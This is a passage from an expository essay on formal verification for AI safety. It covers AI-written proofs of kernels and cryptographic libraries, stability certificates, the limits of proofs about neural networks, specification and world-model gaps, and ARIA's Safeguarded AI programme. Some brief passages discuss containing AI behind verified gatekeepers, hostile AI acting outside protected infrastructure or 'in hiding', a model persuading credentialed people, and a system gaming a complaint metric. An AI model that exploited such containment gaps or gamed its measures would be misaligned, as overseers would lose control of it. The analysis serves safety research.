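The rules excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware, and a determined state could work on an attack for much longer than six weeks. Still, the second test shows that a fairly small verified component can contain a large unverified one, even when an attacker controls the unverified one. People who want to contain AI systems hope to do it in the same way.

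Fisher and colleagues also drew practical lessons from HACMS and similar projects, one of which was to avoid verifying existing code. It is easier to design a program and its proof together than to work out from finished code why it is correct.

### Models that write verified code

In 2025 AI systems still failed many small verification exercises, but by 2026 they were verifying existing code on a large scale. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They solved 82.2% of problems in Dafny, which passes most of the proof work to an automatic solver, 44.2% in Verus, which does something similar for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean. Models may have done worst in Lean because most of their Lean training had been on mathematics.

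Software from real systems is harder to verify, but models were improving at that too. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93% of the proof tasks from an operating system called Atmosphere. That code was still unpublished at the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the proofs. ScienceToStartup, a site with machine-written paper summaries, gives Claude a 98.1% success rate on another benchmark, CLEVER, excluding problems with contradictory premises. *VeriBench* (2026) confirms that Claude solves nearly all of CLEVER. It also criticises many such benchmarks for supplying a description or even a finished specification, whereas a programmer with an existing codebase has to work out what to prove.

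Access to the proof assistant helps models a great deal. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows two models failing to prove a theorem from seL4 after about a minute of thought each. The best results in VeruSAGE-Bench came from letting strong models explore the code, run the checker and revise the proof at their own pace. Checkers can also provide training data. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that writes Rust programs, translates them into Lean, generates specifications and labels each specification with a kernel-checked proof or refutation. Models can then train on these without anyone writing the exercises.

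The largest results came in the autumn of 2026:

- **An operating system.** *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verifies xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. Part of the difference is that the theorem covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, and not just the C.
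- **Signal's encryption.** Google DeepMind verified the library that the Signal messaging app uses for encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Its agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program implements it.
- **Ordinary open-source libraries.** In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. They came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that hunts for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and found bugs that years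 of testing had missed.

xv6 was not designed for verification, so verifying it went against the advice from HACMS. The team that verified the 123 libraries proved security properties, a narrower result than the seL4 team's proof that its kernel meets its full specification.

People still have work to do, but of a different kind. The xv6 researchers laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to Claude contained about three times as much text as their paper. In the Signal project, agents referred about 1% of the codebase to people for review. Automation can still save a lot of time. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had taken three specialists five months. One of the tool's developers has since joined a verification start-up, so an independent replication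 would be useful.

Verified code is also in commercial use. Amazon Web Services has a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy (Lean, 2026). The program has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs over twice as fast as an unverified alternative. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers write it.

A verified program can still fail because of parts that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with strange inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs compiled Lean programs. Random testing had earlier found 325 bugs across several C compilers. The few in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified front end and its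 model of the hardware. Proofs about compiled code, like the three above, remove the need to trust the compiler, but they still depend on a correct description of the processor.

### Certificates

Many safety questions are about whether a controlled physical system, such as a drone or a power grid, settles down or stays within limits. Proving that it does often depends on finding one suitable function. For example, a system's state might be a single number x that halves at every step, and the claim to prove is that x approaches 0 from any starting point.

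Let V(x) = x², which is 0 when x is 0 and positive everywhere else. After one step it becomes (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of what it was. From x = 8, for example, V goes 64, 16, 4, 1. So V shrinks towards 0 from any starting point, and therefore x does too. Checking this takes one line, although the claim covers infinitely many starting points. Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function, and it is a certificate in the same sense as Cole's two factors.

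The obvious function does not always work. Suppose the state has two numbers, and each step turns (x, y) into (0.5x + y, 0.5y). This system also settles at zero, but x² + y² does not prove it, because it rises from 1 to 1.25 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). The function V = x² + 4y² does work. In one step it falls by 0.75x² − xy + 2y², which equals (0.5x − y)² + 0.5x² + y² and is therefore positive unless x and y are both 0. Anyone can check this with school algebra once someone has found the coefficient 4.

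For a simple system like this one, standard methods find the weights directly. If a neural network controls the system, no formula suggests what V should look like. In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis for ARIA's safety programme, Ammann proposes training a second neural network to serve as V. Any state where the checker finds that V does not fall is used as a counterexample in the next round of training. As with a proof assistant, people only have to trust the small checker.

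Other certificates, called barrier functions, show that a system never enters an unsafe state. The reservoir proof used the barrier function "level minus 100", which starts at or below 0 and never becomes positive.

With neural networks, however, the check is no longer a one-line calculation. The checker has to confirm that V falls at every state, and it can't try them all. A common method divides the possible states into small boxes and proves the claim for a whole box at a time. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 boxes. A drone has about twelve variables (its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, in three dimensions each), and would need 10<sup>24</sup>. Real tools need far fewer because they use large boxes where they can, but the computation still grows steeply with the number of variables. AI search helps find V, but checking it still takes this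 computation.

### Why an AI model is a different kind of target

A firewall is a program that decides which network messages to let through. A typical requirement is that no outside message reaches a certain port unless its sender is on a list. AI provers are well suited to proving that a firewall meets such a requirement. The requirement fits on one line and applies to every possible message, and the firewall's author put each rule there for a reason and can explain the program's structure.

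A small neural controller lacks that structure, but its job is still easy to specify. It might take a few measurements and output a steering angle, and engineers can say which angles are unacceptable in which situations. A large language model also lacks that structure, and engineers have no comparable specification for it. "The answer never helps anyone do harm" has no agreed mathematical definition, and harm depends on what people do with the answer.

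Researchers have therefore proved weaker properties of neural networks. The usual one is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input cannot change the output. For an image classifier, a proof might show that no change of up to 1% in each pixel changes the label of a given photograph of a stop sign. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* says that such proofs have reached networks of about a million neurons in specialised cases. It is an unsigned overview, so the number is only a rough guide. Even at that size, each proof covers only small changes to a single input.

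Proofs about networks become hard because fast methods that track only the range of each neuron ignore how neurons depend on one another. Suppose a network copies an input x, between −1 and 1, into two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but such a method uses only the range of each copy, so it bounds the output between −2 and 2. Across many layers this slack multiplies until the bounds are useless.

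An exact method avoids the slack by checking each case separately. In many networks each neuron passes its input on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so a neuron that could do either gives two cases. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and a thousand give about 10<sup>301</sup>. Good tools skip most of these combinations, but they have no general way to skip enough.

How much AI provers help depends on why a proof is missing. AI search can help find a short proof that nobody has found, but a better prover doesn't help if every proof is astronomically long, because a computer still has to write the proof down and check it. Omohundro has argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length, and Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be very large,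 which is why he wants people to design systems for verification from the start.

AI might help by finding unnoticed structure in a network, which would allow a shorter proof. The experiment that Hilton described is a reason for caution, because its shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Two of its researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, also worked on the verification of the 123 libraries. So far their results on ordinary software are many orders of magnitude larger than those on networks.

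Another approach is to leave the network unverified and require a proof with each output, as Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would for programs. A circuit or flight plan could also come with such a proof, regardless of how the model works internally, but advice to a minister could not.

Some theorists claim that the limits are a matter of principle. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. The result depends heavily on the words "never" and "always". A system that sometimes answers "I don't know" would fail this definition of AGI but might still be extremely useful. The result does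 not affect proofs about particular systems performing particular tasks.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

The fullest debate over whether formal verification can make AI safe began in August 2024 with Andrew Dickson's forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson criticised the papers by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues, and Omohundro replied at length in the comments.

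Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool ruled out certain software faults, but it did not guarantee that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place. Omohundro replied that engineers already have good models of the physical world. They build bridges that stand for centuries by following explicit rules, and a proof assistant could check that a design follows those rules.

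Another commenter objected that the rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, which requires specifying that class correctly.

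The next difficulty is complexity. Dickson says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro proposes proving something easier. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has approved it. Engineers could then prove a property of cryptography and hardware, and the people who decide what to sign would judge the biology. This is a good answer for DNA synthesisers because there is a single point at which to block the harm, but Dickson's other example, a chatbot that spreads misinformation, has no such point.

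Dickson adds that nobody could collect the data to set up such simulations. Google researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain ended up with 1.4 petabytes. But a proof does not always need a simulation. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. Its total energy stays constant, so its motion can be bounded arbitrarily far into the future without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function works the same way. Another commenter doubted that anything so neat exists for minds built from neural networks, and Omohundro replied that one can still put constraints on what such minds do.

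Omohundro and Dickson were both partly right about whether AI would help in time. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, a forecast that now looks cautious. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He expected no comparable help with models and specifications before superintelligence, and the 2026 record on that is mixed. In the Signal project, agents wrote the formal description of how Arm processors and Linux processes behave. This is a world model, but of machines that people designed and documented in detail, and no comparable work exists for the human body.

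Dickson's last objection is that having a proof about a machine doesn't let users check that their own machine matches it. A buyer may have a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser but no way to tell whether it describes the one on the bench, and a person using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to check. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Ammann lists the same difficulty among ARIA's open problems, two years after Dickson raised it.

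Some commenters thought Dickson had attacked a position few people hold. One called the DNA example a straw man, because the proposal was to block certain pathogens, not to predict the effects of every sequence. Another pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of harm in place of certainty. Dickson answered that this makes little difference against an adversary, who will look for the remaining 1%. That answer is too sweeping, because a 1% bound that already allows for everything the adversary might do would be worth having. The objection does apply to a bound based on average conditions.

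Omohundro also narrowed the claim in his replies, writing that his main concern was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI and that he and Tegmark wanted proof mostly for mundane things. Another participant said that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro called the problem of AI systems in hiding potentially huge.

### What is now engineering

For software with a clear requirement, verification has become an engineering job. A team with enough computing power can plan to verify a small kernel, a cryptographic library or the isolation layer of a sandbox, including code that already exists. It still needs people who can check the requirement and the description of the machine. Companies are still moving carefully. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but is conservative about updating it because each audit takes so long.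 Automated proofs should help most with such updates, since re-verifying changed code has always taken a large share of the effort.

Controllers for physical systems are an intermediate case. AI can search for certificates, but checking them for systems with many variables is still a research problem, as is showing that the mathematical description matches the equipment. A useful guarantee about the behaviour of a large language model is further away. Nobody has stated the requirement mathematically, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof would exist if they did.

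ARIA's change of plans fits this division. Its programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical sectors under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely. ARIA moved £18 million that it had set aside for training models into verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to any failure of the mathematics.

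In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. One of his reasons is that giving up general AI in favour of verified tools would not be competitive. If developers keep building general models, verified software can limit which machines a model reaches and which commands it can issue, but not what the model persuades a person with the right credentials to do.

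## Specifications and world models: what a proof takes for granted

A proof about an AI system's effects takes the specification and the world model as given, however good the prover is. If proofs become easy to produce, the value of a guarantee will depend mostly on the quality of these two inputs, so it matters whether AI can supply them too.

### One drone, two gaps

Suppose a company wants a proof that its delivery drone will not hurt anyone. Its engineers write a requirement they can state mathematically, which is that the drone never touches a person. Their world model covers how the drone steers, how people walk and how the wind blows, with gusts of up to 12 metres per second. They prove that in this model the drone never touches anyone.

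Then a parcel comes loose in flight and hurts a pedestrian. The drone met its specification because it touched nobody itself. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between the formal requirement and what people meant by it. A week later, a gust of 15 metres per second throws the drone into a cyclist. This time the requirement was what people wanted, but the drone broke it because the proof only covered gusts of up to 12 metres per second. This is a *model gap*, a difference between the model and the world.

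The engineers can tell a faulty requirement from a faulty model by checking whether the formal requirement held in the real event. It held in the parcel accident, so they need to change the requirement. Better wind data would not have helped the pedestrian. In the collision, the requirement failed despite a valid proof, so they need to change the model, since a broader definition of harm would not have helped the cyclist.

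Leaving something out of the world model can also force it out of the specification. If the model contains no parcels, for example, nobody can write a requirement about falling parcels. For this reason, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for a world model that includes every possible future effect relevant to the specification. This is demanding, and they note that more abstract models are easier to prove things about but may predict less accurately.

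### Why a tighter proof may not help

Suppose the engineers prove that, in the model, the chance of harm on any one flight is at most ε. Suppose also that the model's probability for every possible event is within δ of the real one. The smallest such δ is the total variation distance between the model and reality. Harm is one of those events, so its real probability is at most ε + δ.

| Bound in the model (ε) | Model error (δ) | Harmful flights per million, at most |
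|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1,001 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | about 1,000 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 101 |

Making the proof a thousand times tighter lowers the bound by one harmful flight in a million, while making the model ten times more accurate lowers it by 900 in a million. The bound is pessimistic, since much of the model's error may concern harmless details, such as how long a flight takes. But unless the engineers know where the errors are, they can't rule out that all of them concern accidents.

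Errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a system is proved to meet its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, the real system will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With one step a second and p at 1 in 10,000, this guarantees an hour of safe operation with a probability of only about 70%. With p at one in a million, the figure for a full day is about 92%. The reservoir proof in the first section holds forever in its model, but the guarantee for the real reservoir weakens each year unless someone keeps checking the inflow.

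The engineers can estimate δ for wind and pedestrians only from observation. To be 95% confident that fewer than one flight in a million meets a gust above 12 metres per second, they would need about 3 million flights without such a gust. A proof that relies on the model is therefore still subject to the statistical limits that made proof attractive. Modelling still has an advantage over testing the finished drone, because engineers can test the parts of a model separately and reuse them. Weather stations have recorded gusts for decades, and a good model of a motor can be reused for every drone with that motor.

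The size of δ also depends on what the system does. Ordinary flights provide little data about the air in a narrow alley, and an optimising planner might choose the alley because the model wrongly represents it as a safe shortcut. A more capable planner will find more of these errors.

### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow a pedestrian to take any path at up to 2 metres per second, rather than predict one path, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. This narrows the model gap but restricts where the drone can fly. If the drone needs a second to get out of the way, it has to stay 2 metres from everyone. If the model also allows for people who sprint at 8 metres per second, the drone has to stay 8 metres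 away, which rules out most pavements.

Their second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the world well along only one route to its goal, while a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

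The third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where people can criticise them. This is right, and a good reason to build such models even where the guarantee will be weak. But it is a weaker defence of the final risk figure, because anyone who is told "one in a million" without being told δ will be misled.

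### Defining harm

The drone's requirement was wrong but easy to fix. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Defining harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

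One alternative is a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints. That may track harm well until a system optimises for it and learns to discourage people from complaining. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Another option is to train a system to infer people's values from their choices. But different values can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the bus may like buses or may be unable to afford a taxi, so their choices don't show whether they would welcome a free taxi.

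Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying a hard concept. Nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can write a specification for a pedestrian detector. "The car does not hit a pedestrian" is much easier to specify because it concerns positions and speeds. But a proof of that statement must assume something about how often the detector misses people. This moves the difficulty from the specification into the world model, where engineers can at least measure the miss rate.

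### ARIA's modelling tools

In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) predicted that people would eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Ammann's May 2026 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is more modest. It aims to move from cybersecurity to systems such as power grids and medical devices. For scientific models, including those of epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong, so this would leave the model gap open where it is widest.

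ARIA's main idea for making models easier to build is a common mathematical language. At present, someone modelling a power grid might use differential equations for the current in the lines, a hybrid automaton for a breaker that jumps between open and closed while the current keeps changing, and a random process for the weather. A neural network might control the grid. These descriptions come from different traditions, and a tool built for one is hard to apply to the others. ARIA wants a language that can express and combine all of them, and that can handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability.

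The programme is betting on category theory, a general branch of mathematics about objects and the relations between them. Circuits, automata and the structure of a program can all be drawn as diagrams of connected parts, and category theory provides rules for combining such diagrams. If this works, an engineer could connect a model of a substation to a model of a power line and reuse what others had proved about each. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory of data on which SQL databases are based. Her plan also includes a database for AI agents that can refuse new entries that lack a proof. When two agents' changes conflict, the database would identify the constraint they violate.

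The programme aims for specifications that can limit the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This makes sense for a power grid, where no controller can guarantee that there will never be a blackout. Suppose the annual chance of a blackout is 2% without a new controller, and the specification allows the controller to add at most 0.1 percentage points. The proof depends on two modelled probabilities. If each can be off by δ, their difference can be off by 2δ. With δ = 10<sup>−3</sup>, that is 0.2 percentage points, twice the allowed increase. This error is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same grid in the same year both with and without the controller.

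Someone also has to decide what doing nothing means. If it means that a drone carrying a defibrillator stays on the ground, the patient's death counts as part of the baseline. Such a specification never penalises a system for refusing to help, which may be right for a new drone but is doubtful for one that has replaced the ambulance.

Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding work on tools that help people state their goals and the knowledge they have never put into words, and that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions so people can audit the result. In the drone example, a good auditing tool would have flagged the parcel. Another strand of work is on fair ways to combine the views of people who disagree about acceptable risk, since a specification for a power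 grid affects many people who will never read it.

The last safeguard is to monitor the model while the system runs. The drone could use a sensor to compare each gust with the model's limit of 12 metres per second and, if the wind gets close to it, switch to a simpler backup program that lands. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same for self-driving cars, with a smaller set of safety requirements for the backup program. Monitoring could have saved the cyclist if the wind had risen gradually. It works less well when the accident is the first sign that the model is wrong, or when no sensor measures the missing factor.

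### Specifications written by AI

AI-written specifications have been tested most in software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a simple example of why they are hard to check. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Only the user knows which is right. For this reason, Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls checking specifications the central bottleneck.

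Even experts miss errors in short specifications. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. One way to catch such errors automatically is to change a correct answer and see whether the specification still accepts it. In the collection this example comes from, automatic checks found three specifications that the reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

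TiCoder, one of the systems Lahiri describes, instead generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the idea is good because people find it much easier to judge an example than a formula.

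AI systems do worse when the code they are given may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,403 programs, paired with written requirements, and asked for a formal specification for each. Of these programs, 903 were faulty, and the models were not told which. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5, the best at writing specifications that the checker could read, wrote faithful ones for 26%, compared with 25% for the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The true figure for GPT-5.5 may be higher, because many of its specifications were too complicated for the researchers to classify, and because they had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

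The worst outcome, a specification that makes a faulty program pass, occurred with 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model. In more than half of these cases, the specification described the faulty code's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. Repeated attempts with feedback from the verifier helped the two weaker models, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the feedback than without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that feedback can push a model towards describing the faulty code.

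A correct program from the same study shows why such copying is tempting. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by adding all neighbouring cells at each step. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. The verifier proved this at once, but the proof only checks the program against itself. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the task does. This specification was more useful but scored worse, because the verifier could not do the proof by induction that links the step-by-step definition to the formula. Better provers would remove a reason to choose a specification just because it is easy to prove.

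In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to check specifications without asking anyone. They argue that translating a user's wishes automatically "only relocates the trust problem". Voting among many translations does not solve it, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In one task, a program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of one model's 30 translations, 8 shared an error that always allowed the answer −1 and only 5 were correct, so the error won the vote.

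One method has a model write the specification twice, in two formal languages designed to make it construct the requirement in different ways. It accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12% and 43% relative to the best alternative. Disagreement between the versions can also reveal that the task description is ambiguous. However, because both versions start from the same description, the method cannot detect a requirement that the user forgot to mention.

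AI formalization of requirements has been tested less on physical systems. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that turned written requirements for three such systems into formal queries. It also filtered out requirements that the system's model could not express, which is useful because a proof would otherwise leave them out unnoticed.

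### World models written by AI

AI systems can already build some good world models when they have a working environment to compare them against. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a small language model that writes simulators as ordinary code, which must pass verification before use. The accepted simulators matched their environments exactly, and planning with them worked as well as planning with the real environments. But when the language model wrote a whole simulator in one go, it failed if there were more than about eight interacting rules. Larger models should be able to handle more rules, but a city street has many more than eight. *Agent2World* (2025) adds a team of AI testers that run each world model to find errors that checking the code alone would miss. Training on their feedback improved the world models by about 31% on average.

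When nobody can run the true environment, a model that works may still be the wrong one. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, gave five AI models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for formal models of the players, their possible actions and the consequences. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check for completeness and consistency, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' own model. Most of the others added things. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the description ruled out, producing a model with 101 states. All of its game models passed the check, but on average they agreed least with the researchers' versions.

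In less structured situations, such as deciding who gets a scarce resource, four of the five AI models instead left out things that should have been there. Naming a country in an otherwise identical description usually changed the structure of the result, but automatic checks of its meaning barely detected the difference. A verifier uses the world model to work out which outcomes are possible, so a country's name could change what the verifier classifies as safe.

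These results probably make AI look somewhat worse than it is. The comparison penalises some legitimate choices, such as splitting one state into two, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning for the games. They also did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans. Still, passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model is right. Djaffal and colleagues found that agreement depended more on the game than on the AI model, which suggests to them that the hard part is deciding how to represent a situation.

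*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on that first decision. An AI agent would learn a model as it acts, keep a simplified version that a verifier can analyse, and measure how far the two differ. This would estimate part of δ, but engineers would still need observations to estimate the difference between the learned model and the world.

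### Who judges the result

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI progress to make specifications easier to write, because AI systems can suggest them, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. TiCoder shows that this can work for small programs. For the drone, an AI system could show the engineers two possible requirements and the parcel accident, which only one of the requirements counts as harm. The engineers could then see which requirement was better without having to trust the AI system.

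This plan can work even though someone must still judge the result, but only in some settings. At least one candidate has to mention parcels, or there is no difference to show anyone. People also have to be able to judge the cases. Anyone can tell that a falling parcel has hurt someone, but economists may argue for decades about whether a change to a pension system did. AI can produce more cases like the pension one, but that doesn't make any of them easier to decide.

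Observations can show that a world model is wrong, but not that a specification is. An AI system could propose thousands of wind models, test each against weather records and discard the failures without human review, much as an AI prover discards proofs that a kernel rejects. This is a strong reason to expect AI to help more with models than with specifications. But observations are a less complete check than a kernel, because they cover rare events poorly and can't cover situations that have never happened, including those that powerful AI systems may create.

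The processors in the Signal project were an easier case, because engineers can run a chip to see whether the formal description matches it. For the drone, people could reach a useful guarantee by limiting where it flies and recording where the model fails. For a general assistant that advises millions of people, engineers have no such test, and the judges would have to agree on what counts as harm. They would also have to read whatever model the AI system wrote, and its habit of adding unnecessary detail would slow them down even if it had no reason to mislead them.

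## Agent theory and the problem of finding the right definitions

Agent theory is largely a search for definitions of terms like "agent" and "goal". Nobody can check these definitions against observations the way engineers can check a model of the wind. Agent theory is therefore the hardest test for the claims that theory-heavy alignment programmes mainly lack proofs and that AI can supply whatever else they need.

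### Proving, stating and inventing

The history of information theory shows that defining a concept, stating a theorem and proving it are separate kinds of work. In the 1940s engineers already talked about how much information a message carries, but they had no good general measure of it. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the *entropy* of a source, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what it produced. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. With this concept he could state the theorem that no code can, on average, compress a source below its entropy without losing information, and he then proved it.

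A perfect theorem prover would have saved Shannon only the proof. In 1947 nobody could have asked it the question.

A proof assistant's kernel can check only the proof. Someone who has stated a theorem but not proved it may learn that it is false, or that it is true for a reason unrelated to what they meant. Researchers have to justify a new concept by the theorems it makes possible, which can take years. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for tracking AI, describes even the most impressive AI contributions so far as applications of known techniques.

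### A conjecture ready for a prover

Some alignment theory has already reached the stage of proving results. The best example is the conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It builds on Timothy Gowers's idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why. This matters to ARC because a trained neural network is a coincidence of this kind. It scores far better than a network with random parameters, and ARC's programme assumes that something in the trained network's structure explains this.

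ARC makes the idea precise using reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Theorists believe that a deep enough random circuit scrambles its inputs much like a random shuffle, so each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, about 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is around 10<sup>−445</sup>. But a circuit that flips every bit has no such inputs, because its structure guarantees that the final zeros become ones.

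ARC conjectures that a fast checking program exists that reads a circuit together with a hint of reasonable length, and for which two things hold:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, some hint makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

"Fast" and "reasonable length" mean that the time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The other terms are defined just as precisely, so anyone could give the problem to an AI prover today. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to a claim that most complexity theorists think is false, that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof.

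But a prover may never be able to prove the conjecture. ARC thinks that, even if true, it probably does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. AI could still refute it or propose a checking program that seems to work. A refutation might lead ARC to give up on explaining neural networks in its sense and change direction.

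Other parts of ARC's programme are much less exact. ARC describes its matching sampling principle as only a "semi-formalization" of what it believes. ARC also wants to answer the neglected question of what a model should be aligned to with a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's behaviour, even one too slow to use.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on a problem between these extremes. An advanced AI may divide up the world differently from people, and if nothing in its model corresponds to "person", it is hard to see how a rule about people could apply to it. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain what they see with different hidden variables (latents). They ask when one agent can be sure that its variable can be translated into the other's terms.

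Suppose two notebooks each contain 20 coin flips. The first ten are the same in both, and the rest are independent. Let Λ be the list of the ten shared flips. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing about one notebook by reading the other, a condition called *mediation*. Either notebook alone is enough to work out Λ, a condition called *redundancy*. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

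An agent that predicts one notebook from the other has to keep track of these ten flips, whatever else it records. A variable that can be read off each notebook alone contains at most these ten flips. This is why Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to arrive at the same natural latents. They prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. But the guarantee holds only if the agents make the same predictions, and a person and a much more capable AI often won't.

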